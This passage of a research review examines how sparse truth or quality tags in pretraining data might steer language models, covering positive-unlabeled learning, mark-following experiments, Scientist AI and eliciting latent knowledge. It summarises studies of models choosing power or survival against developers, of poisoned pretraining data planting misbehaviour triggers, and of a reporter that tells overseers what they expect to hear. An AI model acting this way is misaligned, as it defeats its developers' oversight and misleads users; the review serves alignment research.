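- unlabeled text: ℓ₋

The negative weight on ℓ₋ cancels the true texts that the second line miscounts. In the example, each tagged measurement text stands for 50 true texts and each tagged political text for 1,000, which gives the correct counts of 450,000 true measurement texts and 250,000 true political ones. A constant propensity of 1.32% would also give the right total, but would split it into 681,000 true measurement texts, more than the corpus contains, and 19,000 true political ones.

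The equivalent in pretraining would be to show the model each tagged political document 20 times as often as each tagged measurement. Given the tag, an ideal model would then reproduce the distribution of true text. But repeating the 250 political documents adds no information, and the model may memorize them. By the usual formula for weighted samples, the 9,250 tags would be equivalent to about 1,800 fairly drawn ones.

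The method depends on knowing the propensities. If developers assume that labelers tag 0.05% of true political texts when the real figure is 0.1%, each tag counts twice as much as it should, and all 500,000 political texts appear to be true. The weights also magnify labeling errors, since one false political text tagged by mistake would count as 1,000 true ones.

When the propensities are unknown, Bekker and colleagues estimate them together with the classifier. Their algorithm estimates which unlabeled examples are positive, fits both models to those estimates, and repeats. They assume that the propensity depends on only a few known features, such as the subject. On eight datasets with biased labels, their algorithm did significantly better than two methods that assume random draws. Those two methods sometimes did worse than treating all unlabeled examples as negative, because they targeted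 the right number of positives but picked the wrong examples.

These tests were easier than pretraining would be, because the experimenters labeled between 20% and 80% of the positives of each kind and specified in the algorithm's input which features had influenced the labeling. Gerych and colleagues also object that the algorithm searches for the best fit, even though many wrong answers fit equally well.

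Their own solutions need different assumptions. One is that the text alone determines whether it is true, so no true text looks exactly like a false one. If this holds, the propensity equals the tag probability wherever that probability is above zero, but skillful fabrications violate the assumption.

### Asking for less than the propensity

Labelers could record their confidence. Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, use the chance that each labeled example is positive to recover its propensity:

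e(x) = p(s=1 | x) / p(y=1 | x)

A tagged political text with a tag probability of 0.05% and a confidence of 50% has a propensity of 0.1%, which is correct. But the confidence has to describe texts of that kind before anyone checks them. An expert who has just verified the text would probably report 100%, which would halve the estimated propensity. Kumagai and colleagues show that consistently over- or underconfident ratings still lead to the best ranking if their order is right. But their method also requires every kind of positive example to have some chance of being labeled.

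If developers only need to rank texts, it may be enough to assume that labelers are more likely to tag the kinds of text that are more likely to be positive. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) uses this assumption to learn a score that ranks texts by their chances of being positive. Developers still have to choose a cutoff to turn the score into a classifier.

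This assumption seems reasonable within politics if labelers prefer clear cases. It fails across the two subjects because a dubious measurement is more likely to be tagged than a political claim that is certainly true. It also fails for fact-checkers, who prefer doubtful claims.

Developers can also accept a range instead of an estimate. A propensity can't exceed 1, so a text is at least as likely to be true as it is to have a tag. That bound alone is nearly useless here, since it only shows that between 0.05% and 100% of political texts are true. If developers could establish that labelers tag between 0.08% and 0.2% of true political texts, the range would narrow to 25% to 63%. That range is still wide, but it would stop developers from assuming that 4% of political texts are true.

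### Can a test find the bias?

Teisseyre and colleagues' test of the random-draw assumption sometimes misses biased labeling. They tried four versions on seven real datasets. When half of the positives had labels, two of the versions kept false alarms to about 5% or less on every dataset. On a set of photographs with strongly biased labels, one of these two detected the bias 57% of the time and the other never did. On several other datasets, both detected it nearly every time. Assuming too high a base rate often led to false alarms.

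The test can miss a subject that has no labels. It assumes that the unlabeled examples most like the labeled ones are the other positives. If labelers tag only texts about measurements, the tags look like a random sample from a corpus in which 45% of texts are true and all the true ones are about measurements. Developers who estimate the base rate from the tags may well get 45%. The presumed positives will then all be about measurements, and the test will wrongly indicate that the labeling was random.

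### A thousand documents at random

Random sampling avoids most of these assumptions. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) mentions labeling a small random sample as one way to find the base rate. If experts check 1,000 random documents instead of the 400 in the earlier example, the margin of error falls from about 5 percentage points to about 3. These margins are about the same for a corpus of a million documents or ten billion.

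Knowing the base rate helps even when the tags are a fair sample. Mansouri and Ben-David show that if no candidate rule is perfect and the base rate π is unknown, no learner can guarantee an error rate below max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π) times that of the best rule. Knowing π removes this limit, which is 2.3 times the best rule's error rate when π is 70%.

An audit also lets developers estimate propensities. About 500 of the 1,000 audited documents would be political, enough to estimate the true share of political text to within 4 or 5 points. Combining that share with the count of 250 political tags gives a propensity of 0.1% for political text, accurate to within about 15% of its value. Developers could then weight the tags by subject without guessing what labelers prefer. They would also notice immediately if labelers had tagged no political documents.

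Random selection would also improve the tags. Labelers who checked 9,250 random texts would find about 2,300 true political texts, nine times as many as in the example, and about 2,800 false texts that they could tag as false. The checking would probably take much longer, because they could no longer skip the hard cases.

Dropping the documents that experts can't settle would bring back selection bias. If experts judge 560 documents true and 240 false and can't decide on 200, the share of true documents in the sample is between 56% and 76%. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 70%, which counts only the 800 documents they settled.

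A thousand documents are also too few to reveal bias against a small group. African-American English made up 0.07% of Welbl and colleagues' corpus, so a random sample of 1,000 documents would have about an even chance of containing none. Developers who want to check their labels for such text have to draw a separate random sample of it.

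## What happens when only a small share of the text is tagged?

A few dozen tagged examples may be enough for a tag to strongly influence a fine-tuned model. It is much less certain that tagging a small share of pretraining text would steer a model, because no published pretraining experiment seems to have tagged only a few percent of the text and measured steering. The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning, from pretraining experiments that didn't measure steering, and from a pretraining experiment that changed the model's default behavior by adding untagged text.

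### Partly tagged pretraining

Google's PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, is an early example of partial tagging. Its developers used a toxicity classifier called Perspective API to find toxic text, and added control tokens for toxicity to part of the pretraining data to steer the finished model away from toxic writing. *Dolma* (2024), which describes a public dataset of three trillion tokens, points out that PaLM 2's developers didn't give the toxicity threshold or the unit of text they scored, and said too little about how they used the control tokens. PaLM 2 is therefore little help in working out how small a tagged share would be enough.

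*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a more recent corpus, of about a trillion tokens, in which a small share of the text is annotated. Its developers wrote first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, for 51.4 million documents and trained on half of the corpus. The annotated documents average 1,041 tokens, so they make up roughly 5% of the text. The classifier that flagged documents raised many false alarms. When the language model Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked 975 documents that had received the highest score, it confirmed only 2.7% as severe and rated 61% as benign. A fixed "bad" tag would have been wrong for most of these documents, whereas a reflection can suit the document it accompanies. But a reflection contains far more information than a tag, so success with reflections wouldn't guarantee success with tags.

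Developers have less reason to label only a small share of the text when a program can supply the labels. *Steerable by Design* (2026), which trained models with 400 million and 3 billion parameters, cut its training documents into short segments so that a second language model could supply the necessary features.

Gao and colleagues varied the share of pretraining text that was tagged, but not down to a low level. In two of their runs, they used only the most common web addresses as tags and gave every other document the tag "unknown". One run used the top 0.2% of addresses, which covered 42% of the text, and the other used the top 2%, which covered 65%. Both models scored slightly lower on standard tests than a model trained with an address on every document, so the rarer addresses also helped. The tests measured general ability without a tag, so they are evidence about default behavior,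 not steering.

In the artificial-grammar experiments in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, the share of tagged texts was fixed at one half. Supplying the tag at test time made the models' predictions substantially better, so tagging half of the texts was enough for the models to learn to use the tags. Korbak and colleagues' late-tagging runs come closer to testing sparse tagging, since in one of them only the last tenth of the training text had tags. But nearly every sentence in that tenth had one, so the runs can't separate the effect of tagging a small share of the text from the effect of starting late.

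### A marker on the useful eighth

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, put a marker on one-eighth of the pretraining text and measured how much knowledge the model stored from it. They generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and workplace, and trained models on them from scratch. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit.

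They then mixed the useful biographies with seven times as much junk, made up of biographies of 100 million other people, so many that the model never saw most of them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, but its capacity for useful knowledge could fall to a twentieth of its level without junk. Longer training repaired most of the damage. After seeing each useful fact 300 times, the model stored a third as much as it had after 100 times without junk, and after 1,000 times it stored about three-quarters as much. Junk that repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people did no harm.

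When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful biography, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. With 300 encounters, the loss disappeared. The model seems to have learned that the text after the token was useful by seeing the same information recur there, since nothing about the token itself indicated this.

This result is encouraging for sparse tags, but "useful" here means "often repeated". A marker on often-repeated falsehoods would presumably help a model store those too. Also, every useful biography had the marker, so a missing marker always meant junk. If labelers tag only 1% of the reliable text in a corpus, a model that learns more from marked text would gain nothing from the marker on the other 99%. It might even learn that text less well, though the experiment didn't test this.

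### Sixty-one marked questions

The most direct evidence on small shares comes from the fine-tuning experiments in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. The main experiment trained three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on 8,000 commonsense multiple-choice questions. "Reward: 5" marked the correct option and "Reward: 0" marked the others, and the models were always trained to give the correct answer.

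The researchers then moved the high mark to a random wrong option. The models chose that option 97–100% of the time, compared with 12–16% for models fine-tuned on the same questions without marks. When the researchers removed the marks, the models still answered 72–78% of the questions correctly on average. An ordinary accuracy test would therefore not have shown how much they depended on the mark.

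Models trained with the nonsense word "Florp" instead of "Reward" followed the mark just as closely. The wording mattered more at test time, when a Qwen3 model trained with "Reward" followed "Florp" 81% of the time, "Temperature" 55% and "Cost" 23%. It also followed kinds of marks it had not seen in fine-tuning, such as "Quality: High" (80%) and a star rating (91%). Instructing the models to ignore the mark made little difference. Qwen3 still followed it on 97% of questions and Gemma on all of them.

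In another test, only some of the training questions had marks. The table shows the models' accuracy when the high mark was next to a wrong option.

| Share of training questions with marks | Gemma | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81.5% | 66.8% |
| 1% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| 2% | 22.6% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 17.2% |
| 10% | 8.0% | 10.4% |

At the 1% setting, 61 of the 6,000 training questions were marked. On unmarked questions, Qwen3's accuracy stayed at about 88%, the same as for a model trained without marks. Gemma's was about 81%, compared with 89% for a model trained without marks, but those two figures come from separate runs. Sparse marks therefore left default behavior largely intact while giving a good deal of control over marked questions.

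These are single training runs, and the models without marks were evaluated on a larger test. The models may also have tended to follow such marks before fine-tuning. Qwen3 fine-tuned on general instructions with no marked questions followed the misleading mark 60% of the time. Replacing 1% of that training set with marked questions raised the figure to 65%, and replacing 5% raised it to 86%. So fine-tuning on unmarked questions may suppress an existing tendency to follow marks, and a few marked questions may restore it. A model would have no such existing tendency for a new tag introduced in pretraining.

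### How reliable must the mark be?

The same study varied how often the mark was right during training, this time on math problems turned into multiple-choice questions. The training target was always the correct answer, even when the mark pointed to a different one. When the mark was right half the time, the models largely ignored it. They began to follow it strongly only when it was right about 86–94% of the time, depending on the model.

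One possible explanation is that a model follows the mark once the mark is more accurate than the model's own reasoning. The models trained with the half-reliable mark solved 81–87% of the problems without it, so a mark would have to be right more often than that to be worth following. The study did not test this explanation and suggests another, that following a mark is easier to learn than solving the problem.

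If the first explanation is right, a model will rely most on a noisy truth tag in the subjects it knows least about. Labels that are right 80% of the time would have little influence on questions the model answers correctly 85% of the time, but a large influence on questions it gets right only half the time. The model would then adopt the labelers' errors mainly where it cannot correct them.

Reliable marks also changed default behavior, but the size of the change depended on the task. As the mark became perfectly reliable, accuracy without it fell to 32–41% on the math problems, but only from 91% to 86% on a set of science questions. The researchers could not determine why accuracy fell so much more on the math problems, since the two tasks also differed in format and training settings.

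A few tags can therefore steer a model's answers, but the model may follow the tag instead of the property that the tag records. When the mark agreed with the truth on every training question, the model could answer all of them correctly by following the mark alone. A model pretrained with "true" tags could have the same weakness. If a user puts the tag in front of a false claim, the model may continue as though the claim were true.

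One remedy is to include training examples in which the mark is wrong but the target answer is right, since less reliable marks had less influence on the models' answers. However, this would also weaken the steering the tag is meant to provide. A more explicit tag might help when two tags conflict. When the right option was tagged "Correct answer" and a wrong one was tagged with a high reward, Llama followed the correctness tag 97% of the time, and Qwen3 followed the reward only 14% of the time. But the models were still relying on a tag to identify the right answer.

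### Learning which source to believe

A tag can also affect how much a model learns from the text that follows it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by fine-tuning Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, on facts about famous people.

They replaced each person's name with an alias, such as "xyz", and wrote definitions stating which person the alias stood for. Each definition began with a tag, which was a random string of six characters. Training had two stages:

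1. The model trained on definitions along with questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions under one tag always agreed with the answers. If the definition said that xyz was Cleopatra, for example, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions under the other tag always contradicted the answers.
2. The model trained on definitions of new aliases, some under each tag, with no questions or answers.

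The researchers then asked about the new aliases without using any tags. The model answered more accurately if the definition had come with the reliable tag, even though it predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small but clear over 20 runs. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it, so the first stage had changed what the model learned from new statements.

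The effect shows up in untagged answers, so the model's default behavior changed. But the new definitions all had tags, so the result doesn't show that the effect carries over to untagged text. Tags were also common in the first stage, where half of the people had definitions under one tag or the other. A sparsely tagged corpus would give a model far fewer chances to learn which tag to trust. The result may be more relevant to web addresses and other signs of a source that already appear in ordinary text.

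Krasheninnikov and colleagues also varied how consistently each tag went with true or false definitions. The model treated definitions under both tags alike when the tags carried no information, and more differently as the tags became more consistent. At 95% consistency, the model relied more on the tags than on answers it had seen that showed which definitions were true. It absorbed false definitions under the tag that usually marked true ones better than it absorbed true definitions under the other tag.

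Larger models showed a stronger effect, which first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. This is partly because the task requires knowledge that small models lack, such as where Socrates lived. But the effect didn't depend entirely on knowledge from pretraining, because a much smaller model trained from scratch on an artificial task with numbers also showed it weakly.

One result doesn't fit. The researchers gave some of the new definitions a third tag that the model had never seen. When asked for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with this tag than on those with the reliable one, and the researchers don't know why. When they combined the two stages into one, the anomaly disappeared and the model absorbed definitions with the reliable tag better.

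One possible explanation is that the model mainly learned to distrust the unreliable tag, and that familiar tags in general reduced how much it learned for use without them. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that training on medical textbooks changed the model less when the text opened with a familiar sentence. But facts in their experiment still carried over well from tagged to untagged use, so this explanation is at best incomplete. On this test, the two-stage experiment is better evidence that a model can learn to distrust a tag than that it can learn to trust one.

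### Guessing the missing labels

A model can also use a small number of labels to guess the missing ones before it learns to write text that fits a given label. *DuNST* (Feng, Yi and colleagues, 2022) used this approach in fine-tuning, with positive or negative labels on 5% of a set of film reviews and topic labels on 3% of a set of news articles.

The model learned to generate text for a given label and, at the same time, to predict the label of a given text. In each round of training, it predicted labels for the unlabeled texts, generated some new texts, and trained on both sets along with the texts that had real labels. For every text with a real label, it trained on one generated text and 30 texts with predicted labels.

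A separate classifier, trained on all the real labels, checked whether the finished model's writing matched the requested label. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the model scored 93.1 for sentiment and 93.6 for topic. Ordinary fine-tuning on only the labeled texts gave 75–84 for sentiment and 83–88 for topic, depending on the model. Real reviews and articles scored 96.2 and 94.9. Labeling a few percent of the text gave some control, and adding guessed labels brought the scores close to those of real text.

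Nearly all of the improvement came from the guessed labels. The sentiment score fell to 83.4 when Feng and colleagues left them out, but only to 91.8 when they left out the model's own texts. This supports training a classifier on a small set of judgments and using it to tag everything else. It doesn't show that a language model would extend sparse tags to untagged text without a classifier.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports a related result for classifiers used to filter pretraining data. Classifiers trained on labels for whole documents or sentences judged single tokens nearly as well as those trained on labels for individual tokens. Cheap, coarse labels can therefore be quite effective, at least for properties that a classifier can detect in the text.

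Sentiment and topic are easy properties of this kind. The unlabeled reviews and articles also came from the same sources as the labeled ones, so the film-review experiment measured steering on tagged subjects, not whether it would carry over to new ones. For truth, the guessed labels would also contain the classifier's mistakes. Feng and colleagues leave open whether their method would work with much larger models, where they expect a few labels to give only a very weak signal.

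### One percent of added text, and no tags

A small amount of text can greatly change a model's default behavior if it adds examples of the wanted behavior. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they added untagged synthetic documents, such as articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

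The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each, one of which would serve an AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The prompt described the model as an AI assistant. In the scenarios that the added documents had covered, the ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. In the other scenarios, which the researchers had taken from a textbook and kept out of the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. The improvement therefore extended to new situations, although these were about the same general subject.

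Removing most of the text about AI helped less. The resulting model chose the bad option in 31% of the covered scenarios and 22% of the others. Adding documents about badly behaved AI raised the rate from 45% to 51% in the covered scenarios and didn't change it in the others.

The difference lasted through later training. Every model went through the same instruction tuning and preference training, and was then tested with a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behavior. The ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model with the added good examples chose it 9% of the time. After the later training, the models with added text scored 2–4 points lower on average on tests of general ability. The scenarios were simple multiple-choice questions, so choosing the good option doesn't guarantee good behavior in a long, realistic task.

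Tice and colleagues added new text, whereas tagging leaves the text itself unchanged, so this experiment doesn't necessarily contradict the calculation that tagging 1% of a corpus hardly changes the model's default behavior. Their documents were also highly concentrated, with an average of 2,815 examples of good behavior for each of the 2,671 scenarios they covered. Ordinary web pages rarely discuss such situations in detail, so the new documents probably made up a large share of the relevant text, even though they were only 1% of the total.

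The prompt may also have helped. It instructed the model to answer as an AI assistant, and the added documents were about AI systems, so the prompt could bring out what the model had learned from them, much as a tag would. There was no comparable reason for the model's default behavior to change on questions about tax law or medicine. To improve its accuracy on those subjects in the same way, developers would have to add a lot of accurate text about each.

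The good examples also worked when they were added late. Tice and colleagues added about 500 million tokens of them either only in the last tenth of training or in a short extra stage at the end. Before instruction tuning, these late additions had a larger effect than examples spread throughout training. After instruction tuning, the model with examples throughout chose the bad option 13.2% of the time. The model with examples only in the extra stage did nearly as well, at 15.2%, with about a tenth as much added text. In Korbak and colleagues' experiments, however, tags worked better when they were used from the start than when they were added late. One reason may be that a model has to learn what a new tag means, while it already knows the words in plain English documents.

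### Count or share?

If steering depends on the number of tagged documents rather than their share, a fixed set of expert labels will remain useful as corpora grow. If it depends on the share, ten thousand tagged documents would have almost no effect in a corpus of ten billion, where they would be only one in a million.

The best evidence that the number of documents matters comes from research on attacks. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) studied how an attacker could plant documents in pretraining data so that a certain trigger makes the model misbehave. The attack needed nearly the same number of documents for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, even though the planted documents' share of the training text fell by a factor of about 40 over that range.

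A rare tag resembles a rare trigger, and both could plausibly keep their effect when most of the training text lacks them. A network represents each input token as a list of numbers, and training changes that list mainly when the token occurs. A billion documents without the tag therefore barely change the tag's list, although they do change the rest of the network, which uses that list.

By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk text suggests that the share of useful text matters. Without the marker, the model was trained on each useful fact 100 times whether or not the corpus contained junk, so only the share changed. It still stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge when the useful text was diluted. Adding the marker removed most of this disadvantage.

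These findings may be compatible, because the models had different things to learn. The attacks taught a model to link a trigger to one kind of behavior, whereas the biographies contained a huge number of separate facts, which had to share the network's capacity with the junk. Learning a "harmful" tag could be similar to learning a trigger if the model already represents harmful text as a category. Learning a "true" tag could be more like learning the biographies if the model has to learn separately what is true in each subject. The number of documents needed would then grow with the number of subjects, though perhaps not with the size of the corpus.

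The test with 61 marked questions can't show whether the count or the share matters, because both rose together. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* points out that separating them requires mixtures of different sizes. For example, researchers could put 61 marked questions into sets of 6,000 and 60,000, and compare both with 610 marked questions in the larger set. If the count matters, the two models with 61 marked questions should follow the mark about equally often. If the share matters, the model with 610 in the larger set should match the one with 61 in the smaller set. A pretraining version would cost more, but it could start with small models and a harm tag, since a program can supply any number of harm labels and the researchers can then hide all but a few.

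## Could a small stock of certified facts teach a model to report the truth on everything else?

The most developed plan for doing this is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded. Bengio and colleagues would train a network called the Predictor to estimate the probability that a statement is true, whereas an ordinary language model continues a text. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor might return 0.05 for the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030".

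Bengio and colleagues' wider aim is safety. They hope that training a model only to judge statements will keep it from picking up human goals, as models that learn to imitate human writing may do. The plan is relevant to sparse labeling because the Predictor must be right about subjects where almost nobody can certify anything.

### Facts and claims

Before training, a program would convert all the text into two kinds of records, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Measured values, outputs of executed computations and proven results would become factual records, and everything else would become a record of who said what, where and when. LawZero gives the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 as an example of a factual record. "Red is the best color" would become a record that a certain person said it.

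The truth labels are sparse because only the factual form marks what a statement says as true, although the tagging is dense in the sense that every record has one form or the other. In positive-unlabeled learning terms, the certified facts are the labeled positives, and the contents of people's claims are the unlabeled examples. A claim record doesn't imply that the claim is false, and the record itself is true because the person did say it.

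The two forms are harder to tell apart in the examples than in the definition. Bengio and colleagues give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of a verified fact, and LawZero lists the statement that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer as another. Neither is a single measurement, a computation or a proof, and Bengio and colleagues say elsewhere that scientific theories people communicate are claims. The meaning of the factual form will depend on how people decide such cases.

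Mistakes in factual records could be harmful because the training target treats these records as certain. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe a weather station whose wind gauge jams and keeps showing "no wind". If "there was no wind" is recorded as fact, the Predictor has to treat a falsehood as certain. If only the gauge's reading of zero is recorded, the record is true, and the Predictor can still work out from other evidence that the gauge has failed. Narrow records like this are safer but contain less information about the world. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors and recommend checking the data and giving more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

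### A flat Earth that accelerates upward

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the method with a claim from the Flat Earth Society's FAQ page that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². An ordinary language model trained on that page learns to repeat the claim, whereas the Predictor would learn only that the page made it in 2025. The Predictor would treat the claim's truth as a hypothesis, and they expect it to assign that hypothesis a negligible probability because the claim conflicts with most of the other data.

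Certified measurements of gravity at the equator and near the poles would count against the claim that the Earth is flat and accelerating upward, even if nobody had ever labeled a statement about the Earth's shape. A rigid plane accelerating upward would give the same reading everywhere, but instruments measure about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 near the poles. Merely observing that a dropped ball falls would not help, because it would also fall on a round Earth with gravity.

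This is how a small stock of facts is supposed to cover a much larger number of claims. A claim doesn't need its own label if the Predictor can work out what the claim implies and compare that with something certified. Nobody has run the flat-Earth example, though, so the Predictor's negligible probability for that claim is only an expectation.

### Truth as a hidden variable

Most text outside mathematics and formal science would enter the dataset as claims, so the factual form could be rare or absent in many subjects. In ordinary training with sparse tags, no term in the loss connects tagged text with untagged text. Bengio and colleagues add such a connection by requiring that, for each record of someone asserting X, training include the truth of X as a hidden variable that helps explain the assertion.

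A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record, such as that the author had a reason to lie. The Predictor then assigns probabilities to these statements. The Explainer can choose most of them freely, but it always has to include "X is true". If that is the only hidden statement, the probability of the record is

p(A wrote X) = p(A wrote X | X is true) · p(X is true) + p(A wrote X | X is false) · p(X is false)

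The loss on a claim now depends on the probability that the claim is true. Training on the claim therefore adjusts the Predictor's answers in the factual form, even in a subject with no certified facts.

Suppose X starts with a 50% chance of being true, and each source asserts X 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Otherwise the source asserts the opposite. The probability that X is true rises to 80% after one source asserts it, 94% after two, and 98.5% after three. The hidden variable lowers the loss because it predicts agreement. Two such sources agree 68% of the time, compared with 50% if their statements were unrelated.

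Certified facts can show how reliable a source is, because its accuracy on claims that measurements have settled is a guide to its accuracy on the rest. In a related finding, fine-tuned models absorbed more from new definitions when those definitions carried a tag that had proved reliable.

The formula alone doesn't establish that the hidden variable represents truth. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout leaves the sum unchanged, although a few certified facts should be enough to settle which is which. A harder problem is that the variable could represent "most people believe X" instead of "X is true". The 98.5% figure assumes that the sources err independently. If they copied one another or learned the same misconception at school, their agreement is evidence of a shared belief and may be only weak evidence about the facts.

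### Two premises

Bengio and colleagues assume that facts usually explain claims better than other claims do. A single fact about a chemical can explain what textbooks, laboratory reports and safety sheets say about it in several languages. Facts also constrain one another in a way that records of claims do not, since two people can contradict each other and both records will still be true. A model that includes the facts should therefore predict the claims better than one that treats each claim as a separate event.

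Facts influence what people write mostly through what people believe. Once a model has inferred what a writer believes, the fact hardly improves its prediction of what the writer will say. The fact is useful mainly for explaining why many writers share a belief. It explains agreement about the boiling point of water well, because anyone can measure it, but it doesn't explain a popular error that spread from one famous book as well as the book does. The premise is therefore most plausible in subjects with plenty of measurements, which are also the subjects with the most certified facts.

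The other premise is that language lets the meaning of "true" extend to new subjects. The same words can state a fact or report what someone claims, and language models can already interpret sentences they have never seen. Bengio and colleagues argue that the meaning of "X is true" also has to fit how X relates to paraphrases, translations, measurements and statements that contradict it. A model that gave the phrase another meaning would need a longer description of the data, so training should favor the intended meaning.

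Some evidence suggests that models represent truth in partly the same way across different kinds of statements, which supports this premise, although they also have narrower representations. But in Krestnikov's math experiments, making a false rule longer didn't lead the models to reject it, which casts some doubt on the argument from description length. The result doesn't refute that argument, because his models had no certified facts or hidden variables to learn from.

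Bengio and colleagues present both premises as assumptions that experiments have to check before anyone relies on the factual form in subjects without certified facts.

### No trained system yet

The proposal specifies what contextualization has to achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The same is true of training. The loss must reach its minimum only when the Predictor's answers equal

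Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is a broad prior over possible worlds, Dₙ is the dataset of n records, and Pₙ is the posterior, the probability of statement y given x and all the data. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly for natural language, so the Predictor has to approximate it.

Bengio and colleagues report no trained system. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA was donating computing resources to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* describes a system still under construction. No results from a trained Predictor seem to have appeared by early December.

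Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch on contextualized data, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model could still provide evidence about the method. Fine-tuning would be much cheaper, but success would be hard to interpret because an existing model has already learned how people use the word "true".

Even a successful Predictor would not be truthful by default in the usual sense. When asked what a person would write next, it should answer much as an ordinary language model does. Users would get its estimate of what is true only by asking in the factual form.

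### What certifiers would accept

A model could fit every certified fact and still learn the wrong meaning for the factual form. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) is the best-known account of this problem. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses in its predictions but its users can't observe.

Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks normal. To predict that picture correctly, the system has to represent the tampering somewhere. Its developers therefore train an additional part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using only cases where people are sure of the answer.

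Two very different reporters would do equally well in training because they give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. The "direct translator" answers from the system's own representation of events. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the video, so when a thief fools the camera, it reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel even some of the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces their mistakes.

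For certified facts, the corresponding meanings are "X is so" and "certifiers would accept X". As with "true" and "plausible", more facts of the same kind can't separate the two, because by Bayes' rule

(odds of "is so" against "would accept", after seeing the facts) = (odds before) · p(facts | "is so") / p(facts | "would accept")

If both meanings fit every certified fact equally well, the last ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Certified facts rarely include the statements on which the two meanings differ.

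Christiano and colleagues considered an argument similar to the one from description length. Simulating a person's reasoning seems complicated, so a penalty on complexity might favor the direct translator. But the translator has to convert the system's internal concepts into human ones, and that conversion could get longer as the system grows, while the complexity of human reasoning stays the same. For a large enough system, the human simulator might be simpler.

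Other remedies have similar weaknesses. A penalty on inconsistent answers could produce a reporter that is good at looking consistent. The Alignment Research Center, where the problem originated, discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are harder to predict in *ELK prize results*. A bad reporter could earn this reward by using the system's internal state as a random seed to choose among situations a person would consider possible.

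Christiano and colleagues reject a method once they can describe one plausible case in which it fails. Their counterexamples show that the methods they reject aren't guaranteed to work, but not that those methods are likely to fail.

Friedl and colleagues have since generalized the result, proving that no training method that gives feedback only on a system's behavior can guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. They say their results also apply to Scientist AI, and one of them, Francis Rhys Ward, co-wrote both papers. The theorem doesn't show how often training would go wrong.

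Bengio and colleagues reply that their system expresses its hidden variables in ordinary language from the start, so nobody has to attach a reporter afterward. The Predictor has to use "X is true" to explain what people write, and an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. This gives the factual form a role in explaining text, while a reporter only answers questions. But "certifiers would accept X" could also explain a lot of what people write. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge might never appear in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem.

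### Trusting only the confident answers

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the plan, Bengio argues that a partial solution is enough for safety. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers true, false or unknown. He argues that at worst it will answer "unknown" to some questions it could have settled, but its confident answers would still be trustworthy, given enough data and computing power. People should not take an action unless the Predictor confidently classifies it as harmless.

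Bengio and colleagues define failure using a margin ρ. For ρ = 0.1, the Predictor fails if it gives a statement a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%, or below 5% when the posterior is above 10%. They prove that such failures become vanishingly rare as training continues.

The proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on nearly all the questions that users will ask. Each failure requires the two to differ by more than 5 percentage points, so convergence would prevent failures on those questions. This inference is correct, but nearly all the difficulty is in the assumption, because convergence on new questions is uncertain for a subject without certified facts.

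The guarantee also compares the Predictor with the posterior, not with the world. The posterior can give high probability to false claims if the prior is bad, the data are misleading or the factual form has the wrong meaning.

Bengio's argument is strongest for mathematics. He suggests that, in the worst case, the model will confirm only what people would say can be deduced. If people check proofs correctly, everything they accept is true, so a model that learned "certifiers would accept this proof" would merely leave out some truths. But careful people sometimes accept false claims about the world. In the vault example, the human simulator reports confidently that the diamond is there instead of answering "unknown".

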